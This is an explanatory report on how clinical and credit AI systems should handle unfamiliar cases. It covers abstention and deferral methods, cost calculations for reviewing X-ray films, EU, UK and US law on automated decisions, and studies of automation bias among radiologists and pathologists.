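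Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner can have a guarantee even when new cases bear no resemblance to its training data. The learner needs permission to abstain and a batch of the new cases, though nobody has to label them. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled films.
2. Search for a rival classifier that agrees with it on every training film but disagrees on many of the new ones.
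3. Refuse every film on which the two disagree, then repeat until no such rival remains.

The argument assumes that the true labelling rule is in the family of classifiers being searched and that the trained classifier makes no errors on its training films. The true rule therefore agrees with the classifier on every training film. If the classifier were wrong on many of the new films it still accepts, the true rule would be a rival and the search would not have stopped. The learner also refuses few ordinary films, because every rival agreed with the classifier on the whole training set and will usually agree with it on similar films.

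This is consistent with the theorem by Fang and colleagues that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of OOD case. The theorem applies to algorithms that are given only ordinary cases, while this learner is also given the new ones. Its task is also easier because it can accept an OOD film as long as the classifier labels it correctly.

The guarantee is weak for a group of this size. With n training films and n new ones, the errors the learner makes on accepted films are at most 2ε of all new films, and it refuses at most ε of ordinary films, where:

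ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of cases for which the family of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. With n = 20,000, d = 10 and δ = 5%, ε is about 21%, so the learner could be wrong on 42% of new films. Getting ε down to 1% would take about 14 million training films. Even that assumes a VC dimension of 10, which is tiny compared with that of a modern neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can improve much on this in general, because the combined rate of errors and refusals can't shrink faster than √(d/n), which only halves when the number of films quadruples.

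A guarantee of 1% would still allow the model to miss all 60 unseen films. The method is better suited to outbreaks. A cluster of similar new films can look suspicious as a group even if each one looks ordinary, and a hospital that ran the search every week might notice a new disease after some weeks of cases. The proof also requires the labelling rule to stay the same, so it no longer applies if the hospital decides that a finding it used to ignore now counts as abnormal.

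In a small experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built a test set in which half the images were slightly altered copies of letters the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a leading method for abstaining, had an error rate of 76.8% on this set. Its rule for refusing cases is set without using the new cases. The simplest version of the new method, a program trained to distinguish the training images from the new ones, kept both errors and refusals low. On a more natural test that mixed in capital letters, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.8%. Its failure on the first test therefore depended on someone deliberately finding and repeating the classifier's errors. A spammer might do this, but cases of a disease would not be selected that way.

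Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on each refusal, as Chow did. Their method chooses the refusals that minimise the worst possible cost over every classifier consistent with the training labels. The expected cost per film is at most:

cost of a review × distance between old and new films + 2d × log₂(3n) / n × cost of an error

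The distance runs from 0, when old and new films come from the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It is 0.1 if a tenth of the new films are of kinds that never appear in training and the rest are ordinary. With the group's costs and the same n and d, the bound is then 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8 units per film. Reviewing every film costs 2 units per film, so the guaranteed saving is only a tenth, even with this very simple family of classifiers.

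Both methods also need a program to find the best classifier in a family, and that search can take impractically long even for simple families. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete and efficient algorithms for some basic families, such as classifiers that divide cases with a single straight boundary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that any guarantee against arbitrary change must either assume some structure or let the model abstain in some cases. These results give the hospital group a good reason to let the model abstain, but they can't supply a usable threshold.

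Abstaining can also be unfair. If the training films include few patients from some group, the model may abstain on those patients more often and make them wait longer. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more representative data in such cases, even if it costs more.

### Learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds

A threshold takes no account of who reads the deferred films. In learned deferral, engineers train the system on the experts' answers as well as the correct ones, so that it can learn which cases the experts handle better. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the usual training objective, which charges the system for the model's errors when the model decides, and for the expert's errors plus a fee when it defers. With the hospital group's costs, the system should defer a film when:

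100 × p(model wrong) > 100 × p(radiologist wrong) + 2

If radiologists misread 5% of a certain kind of film, the model should decide alone on any film of that kind for which its own chance of error is below 7%.

CoDoc, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system of this type for medicine. It tuned a range of model confidence scores; clinicians decided the cases within that range, and the model decided the rest. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) also cites an earlier system by Leibig and colleagues that decided only the cases it confidently judged normal and warned radiologists when they seemed to have missed a lesion. It improved the detection rate by 2.6% and the rate of correct "normal" readings by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working alone.

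A system that learns when to defer may learn to defer for the wrong reasons. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods with five uncertainty thresholds for deciding when a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, should defer. They used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. On ordinary photographs, both learned methods at first deferred the right cases, but performance soon fell as they deferred more. One of them had learned to defer mainly photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have read them correctly.

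Wundram and Baumgartner then added noise or blur to the test photographs. On the noisy ones, the same learned method consistently deferred cases the model would have got right and kept the ones it would have got wrong. A threshold method called SWAG gave the best results. It uses the way the network's weights change during training to create a range of plausible networks, then measures how much they disagree. Threshold methods were not always better, though. Monte Carlo dropout, which is widely used, became less accurate the more it deferred, even on ordinary photographs. With some of the other methods, a tiny change in the threshold made the system defer everything.

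The comparison covers one disease and only two learned methods, so it is modest evidence for thresholds in general. More worryingly, in the final test, none of the models classified glaucoma well enough on photographs from a camera absent from the training data to allow a meaningful comparison of deferral methods. Artificial noise and blur were a much milder test than a real change of equipment.

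Choosing between the model and the radiologist can also leave useful information unused. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible diagnoses, in which the model has one clue and the expert has another. Each clue narrows the choice to two, so either of them alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. The two clues together would always give the right diagnosis. The researchers propose that the system ask the expert for the missing information, up to a fixed number of questions, and then decide. In the hospital group, the model has the film, while the ward doctor knows that the patient has been coughing blood. Asking the ward doctor might help the patient with the unknown disease more than a second look at the film would.

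### What a missed film must cost

So far, the only films with a reason for review are those the detector flags and those on which the model is unsure. The group could also review every unflagged film to catch the 36 unseen ones. If reviewers are perfect and the model makes no ordinary errors, the cost per unseen film is:

94,979 × 2 / 36 = 189,958 / 36 ≈ 5,300 units

Reviewing everything is worthwhile only if missing an unseen film does more than about 5,300 units of harm, or 53 times as much as an ordinary error. Missing an infectious disease that spreads through a ward could do that much harm, but missing a harmless bone variation probably would not. If the model correctly labelled half of the 36 films "abnormal" by itself, the threshold would double to about 10,600 units.

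Ordinary errors, by contrast, lower the break-even cost. If the model gets 1% of the other unflagged films wrong, a full review also prevents about 949 errors worth 100 units each, and the break-even cost falls to about 2,600. At an error rate of 2%, preventing ordinary errors is enough to offset the cost of the reviews, as Chow's rule implies.

The group can review more than the flagged films without reviewing every film, by working further down the list from the highest novelty scores. The estimates in the table use the same bell curves as before and show how much extra reviewing each step would require.

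| Films reviewed | Unseen films caught | Review cost per unseen film |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,021 flagged films | 24 | about 420 units |
| The next 41,000 or so | 30 | about 2,700 units |
| The remaining 54,000 or so | 6 | about 18,000 units |

If missing an unseen film costs 5,300 units, the group should review about half of its films and leave the rest to the model. The average of 5,300 doesn't show this because it combines fairly low-cost reviews with very high-cost ones. These figures depend on how well the detector performs on new diseases, which nobody can measure in advance, so they are better for comparing policies than for setting a budget.

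### When confidence ignores the stakes

Jia and colleagues object that a rule like CoDoc's treats every decision as equally important. An abnormality in a bowel biopsy may be cancer or a minor change that needs no treatment. If the model is 99% sure in both cases, the rule lets it decide both without human review, although an error about the cancer does far more harm.

In principle, Chow's rule can account for this by using a different penalty for each kind of decision. If an error about an urgent disease carries a penalty of 10,000 units, the model should decide alone only when its chance of error is below 0.02%. But the group would need about 15,000 calibration films without an error to confirm a rate that low, and few hospitals have that many films of one kind. It is more practical to keep such decisions away from the model altogether.

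Jia and colleagues propose to do this with delegated autonomy. The hospital writes criteria that assign each case to one of three options: the model decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides after seeing the model's answer. The criteria cover the type of task, the patient's history and symptoms, the importance of the decision, the model's confidence, and the known weaknesses of the model and the clinicians.

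They apply the idea to COBIx, a program that sorts bowel biopsies into one normal category and four abnormal ones. Slides that are out of focus or contain the wrong kind of tissue go straight to a pathologist. The program may report a normal result without review when it is confident, but a pathologist reviews every abnormal result, even when the program is confident. About 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal, which limits how much work the program could save.

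For chest X-rays, the hospital group might let the model report a film as normal without human review if the patient is an adult, the film comes from a known scanner, the novelty score is low and the probability of disease is below 2%. Children's films would go to a radiologist without the model's answer, while films the model calls abnormal would go to a radiologist with its answer attached. The law may also require human involvement in some decisions, however well the model has performed.

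These criteria still leave a gap, because the model confidently labels the film with the unknown disease "normal" and no human reviews it. Of the criteria Jia and colleagues list, the patient's history and symptoms are the most likely to prevent this, because they don't depend on the film. A rule that sends a radiologist the film of every patient with unexplained weight loss or a bloody cough would catch some diseases the model hasn't seen and a novelty score misses. Delegated autonomy is still a proposal, and Jia and colleagues give no results showing that it improves care.

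### Choosing a tool for strict requirements

The best tool for a hospital depends on how strict the hospital's rule is for letting a tool decide alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, compared two breast-cancer screening tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, using 1,000 mammograms. Their method, SA-ROC, takes the level of reliability that clinicians demand and finds a low range of scores where enough "no cancer" answers are right to meet it, and a high range where enough "cancer" answers are. The tool may act alone in those two ranges, and a person reviews everything in between, which the researchers call the gray zone.

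The first tool was more accurate overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882, and it left fewer cases in the gray zone when the required reliability was moderate. But when Kim and colleagues required that the tools miss no cancers among the cases they cleared, the second tool could clear 290 of the 1,000 cases and the first only 167.

AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, but a rule that allows no misses depends on the single cancer with the lowest score. A tool can rank most cancers very well but give one a low score, and it then can't clear any case with that score or higher. Kim and colleagues describe the first tool as less safe for this purpose, but neither tool missed a cancer among the cases it cleared. The tools differed in how many cases they could clear at the same observed level of safety.

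The 100% is also uncertain because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 1,000 cases they tested it on. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, 290 cleared cases without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. One more cancer with an unusually low score could change the result, and Kim and colleagues warn that thresholds this strict depend on very few cases.

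The two tools also cleared partly different groups of patients. Both cleared 127 cases, the second alone cleared 163 that the first had left in the gray zone, and the first alone cleared 40. A hospital that accepted a clearance from either tool could have cleared 330 of the 1,000 without missing a cancer in this sample. It would have to repeat the test on its own patients before relying on that, because the share of "no cancer" answers that are right depends on how common cancer is among the people screened.

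## Checking which decisions the law reserves for people

The hospital group's draft rule would let the model report some adults' films as normal without human review. Even if the evidence supports that rule, the law may forbid it or attach conditions. The European Union and the United Kingdom have general rules on automated decisions about people. The United States has no equivalent national law, but several states require a clinician to make certain decisions, such as whether to refuse payment for treatment.

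### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions the article covers.

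An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

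The conditions are stricter for health data, which includes X-rays. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A "normal" report that sends a patient home probably has a significant effect, so the group would need consent or such a law for every film the model decides alone. According to the preamble, such decisions should not concern children, which fits the group's plan to send children's films to a radiologist.

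Rijo notes that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee automatically approve every score. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017 call for meaningful human involvement, not a token review.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were inactive. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber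 has appealed, so a court may examine what those reviews involved.

### When a score counts as the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

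The Court held that Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, and calculating it was itself an automated decision.

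A narrower reading would have left a gap, because SCHUFA could have called its score mere preparation and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The judgment doesn't specify how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The score is probably decisive if loan officers depart from it in 1 case in 100, but probably not if they depart from it in 30 in 100. Even a low rate of departure is ambiguous, because officers may agree with a score simply because it is right. The Court considered only credit scores, but its reasoning might also apply to a supplier that runs the X-ray model and sends its answers to a hospital where radiologists accept nearly all of them.

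In a second case, C-203/22, the Court held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to reach an automated decision. Rijo adds that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court, and can't use it to refuse to answer.

The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025. One change would clarify that an organisation may automate a decision under the article's exceptions even if a person could have made it. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text circulating among national governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments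 had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new text.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

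Article 14 does not generally require a person to examine each case before the output takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm the match separately. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 by having trained staff monitor its lending model and still break Article 22 if nobody looked at individual refusals.

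These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a part of the Digital Omnibus that became law, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. An X-ray model that forms part of a medical device would normally have the later date.

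### The United Kingdom's rules since February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which appear in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. An organisation may automate significant decisions even if they fit none of the three EU exceptions, but it must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

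Sensitive data, including health data, still face tighter limits. An organisation can use them in an automated decision if the person gives explicit consent. Without consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The hospital group would therefore face much the same obstacle in Britain as in the EU. *What is ADM?* (2026), by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a close parallel of automated decision-making (ADM) that falls under these rules, a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement.

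The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that, for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should take account of the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If radiologists reviewed a random 5% of the model's "normal" reports, the other 95% would still be solely automated.

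The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which comes after the decision and only if the person affected asks for it. The organisation must normally respond within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. That delay may be tolerable for a refused loan, but a patient with an untreated infection may not be able to wait a month, and is unlikely to challenge a report that shows nothing wrong.

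Organisations may misjudge whether their software makes decisions or only supports them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the regulator's finding that many employers said their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published the current version for consultation in March 2026, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations defining which kinds of human involvement are meaningful, so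 a review process that passes today might not pass later.

### Insurance denials and state rules in the United States

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

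Other states have passed similar laws. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgment. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. The Texas wording is stricter in one respect, because a rule that only requires a doctor to decide might allow a doctor to sign a denial largely written by software.

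California also has general rules on automated decisions about consumers. Its privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions closely resemble the ICO's. However, the rules exclude much of the data in loan applications, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

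### Why a case's novelty seldom matters in law

None of these rules makes the need for human involvement depend on how unusual the case is. Under Article 22, a bank that automatically refuses a loan needs the same legal basis whether the applicant is a salaried employee like thousands in the training data or someone unlike any of them. The ICO considers film recommendations unlikely to have a significant effect, so a streaming service normally needs no human involvement, even for a viewer whose tastes are unlike anyone else's.

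Some provisions could help someone with an unusual case. SB 1120 forbids an insurer's software to base its determination solely on data about a group, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance. The ICO warns that what is true of a large part of the population may not be true of an individual. None of these requires a novelty score or human review of unfamiliar cases.

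Basing a rule on the decision's effect makes sense because an organisation knows beforehand that refusing a loan is serious, whereas its detector may fail to flag an unfamiliar applicant. If the law required human review only above a certain novelty score, the company that chose the detector would largely decide how many people received one.

But an effect-based rule can leave reviewers little time for each decision. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and has 1,000 hours for reviewing them. If an officer must examine every refusal, each gets an average of six minutes. If the bank could review only the 1,000 most unusual refusals, each would get an hour, but the other 9,000 would get no human review. A bank that must review every refusal can still use a novelty score to give unusual ones more time, as long as even the most ordinary refusal gets a meaningful review.

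For the hospital group, the legal test and the novelty test are separate. Sending the flagged films to radiologists leaves those decisions to people, but it does not create a legal basis for automating the rest.

### Rules that let a system approve but not refuse

SB 1120 prevents software from denying care but appears to allow it to approve a request. One sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could include an approval. But that sentence refers to an older provision that limits only who may deny or modify a request, so it seems more likely to cover only denials and modifications.

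The UK has a similar rule for the police and other law enforcement bodies. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), in the Data Protection Act, defines a decision as significant only if it adversely affects the person. The restrictions would therefore apply to a system that penalised someone but not to one that dropped them from an inquiry.

The general EU and UK rules do not follow this pattern. Article 22 covers legal effects whether or not they are harmful, although the preamble's credit example is a refusal. The ICO lists both approving and refusing a public benefit as decisions with a legal effect. It also finds no meaningful human involvement in its example of a bank that automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, which the customer may welcome.

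An approve-only rule protects people with unusual cases from a model's mistaken refusals. A patient with a rare disease may need a treatment that seldom appears in the data used to build the insurer's software, and a clinician must consider the request before the insurer can deny it. But the rule doesn't prevent mistaken approvals. An unnecessary scan mostly costs the insurer money, while a borrower who gets a loan too large to repay may lose a home.

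It is also sometimes unclear which answer is the refusal. A "normal" result on a chest X-ray can end the search for a disease and so deny the patient further care, even though it sounds favourable. "Abnormal" usually leads to more tests. An approve-only rule designed to protect patients would therefore let the model report "abnormal" without review and send every "normal" to a radiologist, the reverse of the group's draft rule. This would save little work, because only a tenth of the films are abnormal.

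### One loan application handled in three ways

Suppose a freelance film-maker applies for a bank loan. Foreign broadcasters pay the applicant twice a year, and the income has been steady for a decade. The bank trained its own model on people with monthly salaries, so the model treats the ten months without a payment as unemployment and recommends refusal with 97% confidence.

In the first version, the bank sends the refusal automatically. In the second, a clerk signs it off but has no power to overturn it. In the third, an officer reads the application, the bank statements and the broadcasters' contracts before the bank replies, and may approve the loan even if the model recommends refusal.

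| Who handles the application | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies | Lawful with safeguards, if it uses no sensitive data |
| A clerk who cannot overturn the model | The same | The same |
| An officer who examines it afresh | Outside Article 22 | Outside Articles 22A to 22D |

In the EU, the bank would probably defend the automatic refusal as necessary for a contract. A regulator could object that an officer could have made the decision instead, an objection the Commission's proposal was meant to remove. If the exception applies, the film-maker can ask for a person to review the case and can send in the contracts. In the UK, the bank doesn't need this exception, but it must explain the refusal and give the film-maker the same opportunity. In both places, this protection helps only applicants who ask for a review.

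The clerk's signature doesn't change the legal position. In the UK, it could lead the bank to break the law over a decision it could lawfully have automated, because managers who believe the clerk makes the decision may not tell the applicant about the right to human intervention.

The officer's review takes the decision outside these rules only if it can affect the result. If an outside agency calculated the score and officers refused nearly everyone who scored low, the agency's calculation could itself be an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. If the officer opened the file only after the bank had sent the refusal, the ICO would treat the review as human intervention in a decision the model had already made.

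In the United States, a bank could generally use any of the three methods. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it does not require a person to make the decision. So the film-maker might receive a letter citing irregular income even though nobody at the bank had read the contracts.

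## Finding out whether human review corrects the model

The break-even figure of about 5,300 units for reviewing every unflagged film depends on the assumption that radiologists never make mistakes. The legal rules on meaningful review also depend on an assumption, that a reviewer can improve on the model. To do so for an unseen disease, a radiologist must read the film better than the model does and keep to that reading after seeing the model's confident "normal". Experiments with doctors and other participants give reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

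### How people compare with models on unfamiliar cases

People may do better than a model on cases that its training data lacks, because they have seen far more of the world. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this with three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. In two tasks, participants read a short profile of someone who had been arrested and predicted whether that person would break the terms of their pretrial release (ICPSR) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). In the third, BIOS, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

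The researchers trained a simple model for each task and left one kind of case out of its training data. The ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were OOD. For BIOS, the OOD cases were biographies shorter than 281 characters. In each task, 1,296 online participants each judged ten familiar cases and ten OOD ones. The table gives the accuracy of the 216 participants per task who worked without the model, and the model's accuracy on the same cases.

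| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, OOD cases | Model, OOD cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead over people shrank on OOD cases in all three tasks, and in ICPSR people moved slightly ahead. But people were also less accurate on young defendants than on older ones, by about five points in both ICPSR and COMPAS. The model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points in ICPSR and 9.4 in COMPAS. People and the model both ended up close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. People did better on the OOD cases only in BIOS, where the model still beat them by eight points.

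The remaining participants saw the model's predictions and explanations, some only while practising and others also while judging the test cases. None of these human-model teams significantly outperformed the model alone on OOD cases, and in BIOS they all did significantly worse. Seeing the model's predictions raised people's accuracy in BIOS, because the model was better at the task than they were. Seeing them also made people more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong.

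The participants were not judges or recruitment experts, and most finished in about ten minutes. But the OOD cases were unfamiliar only to the model, since everyone has met young people and read short texts. That should have favoured the participants, as should the researchers' choice of the age and length limits that most reduced the model's accuracy. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will do better than a model just because a case is new to it.

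Doctors know much more about their subject than these participants did, but a particular doctor may also never have seen a disease rare enough to be missing from a training set. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic doctors written descriptions of 40 rare diseases. Working alone, mid-career doctors diagnosed 42% correctly and senior doctors 59%. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% right. The hospital group's radiologists have an easier task in one respect, because they need only recognise that a film is abnormal and can name the disease later.

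People could still make up for a weak model if they relied on it less on OOD cases. Chiang and Yin studied this under covariate shift in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that Chiang and Yin found people relied on the model more on OOD cases, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that people relied on the model less on OOD cases for defendants, but slightly more for biographies. They suggest that the shorter biographies left participants unsure, so they turned to the model. If that is the general pattern, people rely on a model most when a case is unfamiliar to them too.

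### When the displayed answer is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in 2023 by giving radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors trained in how such systems work. Sánchez treats these results as early signals, because each rests on a single study or on a design with weaknesses, and they don't establish how large the effect is in daily practice.

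A larger trial shows how often doctors recover from a model's mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from images of lung tissue. Each pathologist read every case once with the model's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. The predictions raised overall accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut the median time per case from 95 seconds to 76. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points for less experienced pathologists and 4.4 for senior ones.

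The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of these (22%), the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93, and a different wrong diagnosis in one.

All eight pathologists read the same cases, so the 120 readings cover only about 15 cases, and a few unusually hard ones could strongly affect the result. Guo and colleagues also did not choose these cases for being unfamiliar to the model. The 22% figure is therefore a rough guide to how review might work on unseen diseases, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

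The model also raised the pathologists' agreement with each other from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is welcome when the model is right, but it weakens the protection that a second reader normally gives. Suppose two radiologists would each miss a new disease in half of the films that show it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in the same quarter of the films, but if both tend to follow the same wrong answer from the model, that share could approach half.

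### Separating automation bias from difficulty

The 93 matching errors shouldn't all be attributed to automation bias, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong when reading the case without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to the model's wrong one.

These numbers also limit how accurate the pathologists could have been on these cases without the model. Their unaided diagnosis was right in the 12 readings that changed, and may have been right in the 26 that ended right and the one with a different error. They were therefore right in at most 39 of 120 readings, or 32.5%, compared with 83.2% on all cases. The cases the model got wrong were hard for the pathologists too, and most of the errors would have happened without the model.

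Automation bias was still substantial where it could occur. Of those right diagnoses, which numbered at most 39, doctors changed at least 12 (at least 31%) to the model's wrong one. They may have changed some of the 12 for other reasons, since doctors don't always reach the same diagnosis when they read a case twice.

The hospital group can measure the two effects separately with films of a disease it has withheld from the model's training. It would choose 200 films that the model wrongly labels "normal" and mix them with ordinary films so that they don't stand out. Radiologists would read 100 of them without the model's answer and 100 with it. Suppose they recognise 70 of the first hundred as abnormal and 50 of the second:

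loss from difficulty = 100% − 70% = 30 points

loss from automation bias = 70% − 50% = 20 points

With samples of this size, the second figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The two losses need different remedies. Changing how or when the system displays its answer might recover some of the 20 points but none of the 30. Recovering those would take better training, a further scan or more information about the patient.

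### Studies in which reviewers did better

Other recent studies are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate displayed. The experts' estimates improved overall with the model's help. The rate of automation bias, which the researchers defined as a correct judgment overturned by wrong advice, was about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

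Rates of automation bias depend heavily on the denominator. The 12 changed diagnoses in the lung trial make up 0.2% of all assisted readings, 10% of those with a wrong prediction, and at least 31% of those in which the pathologist had been right and the prediction was wrong. The last rate is the most useful for judging a reviewer, because it includes only cases where wrong advice could replace a right answer. A hospital that reads of a low rate of automation bias should check its denominator.

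Half of the estimates in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment were made under time pressure. This did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts also gave the model more weight when they were short of time. Researchers often measure this weight as the fraction of the distance that a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

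An expert who first estimates 40%, sees a model's estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's estimates had almost as much influence on experts' final estimates as the experts' own first estimates did.

Giving the expert's and the model's predictions equal weight is sensible when the two are equally reliable and make independent errors. If both are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, averaging them reduces the typical error to about 7. If the model's typical error rises to 30 points on an unfamiliar kind of tissue, averaging gives a typical error of about 16, and the expert would do better alone. The best weight for the model is then only 0.1. *Warnings and Endorsements*, which studies prediction tasks like this, hypothesizes that people adjust a model's predictions by similar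 amounts on outliers and ordinary cases, when they should adjust more on outliers.

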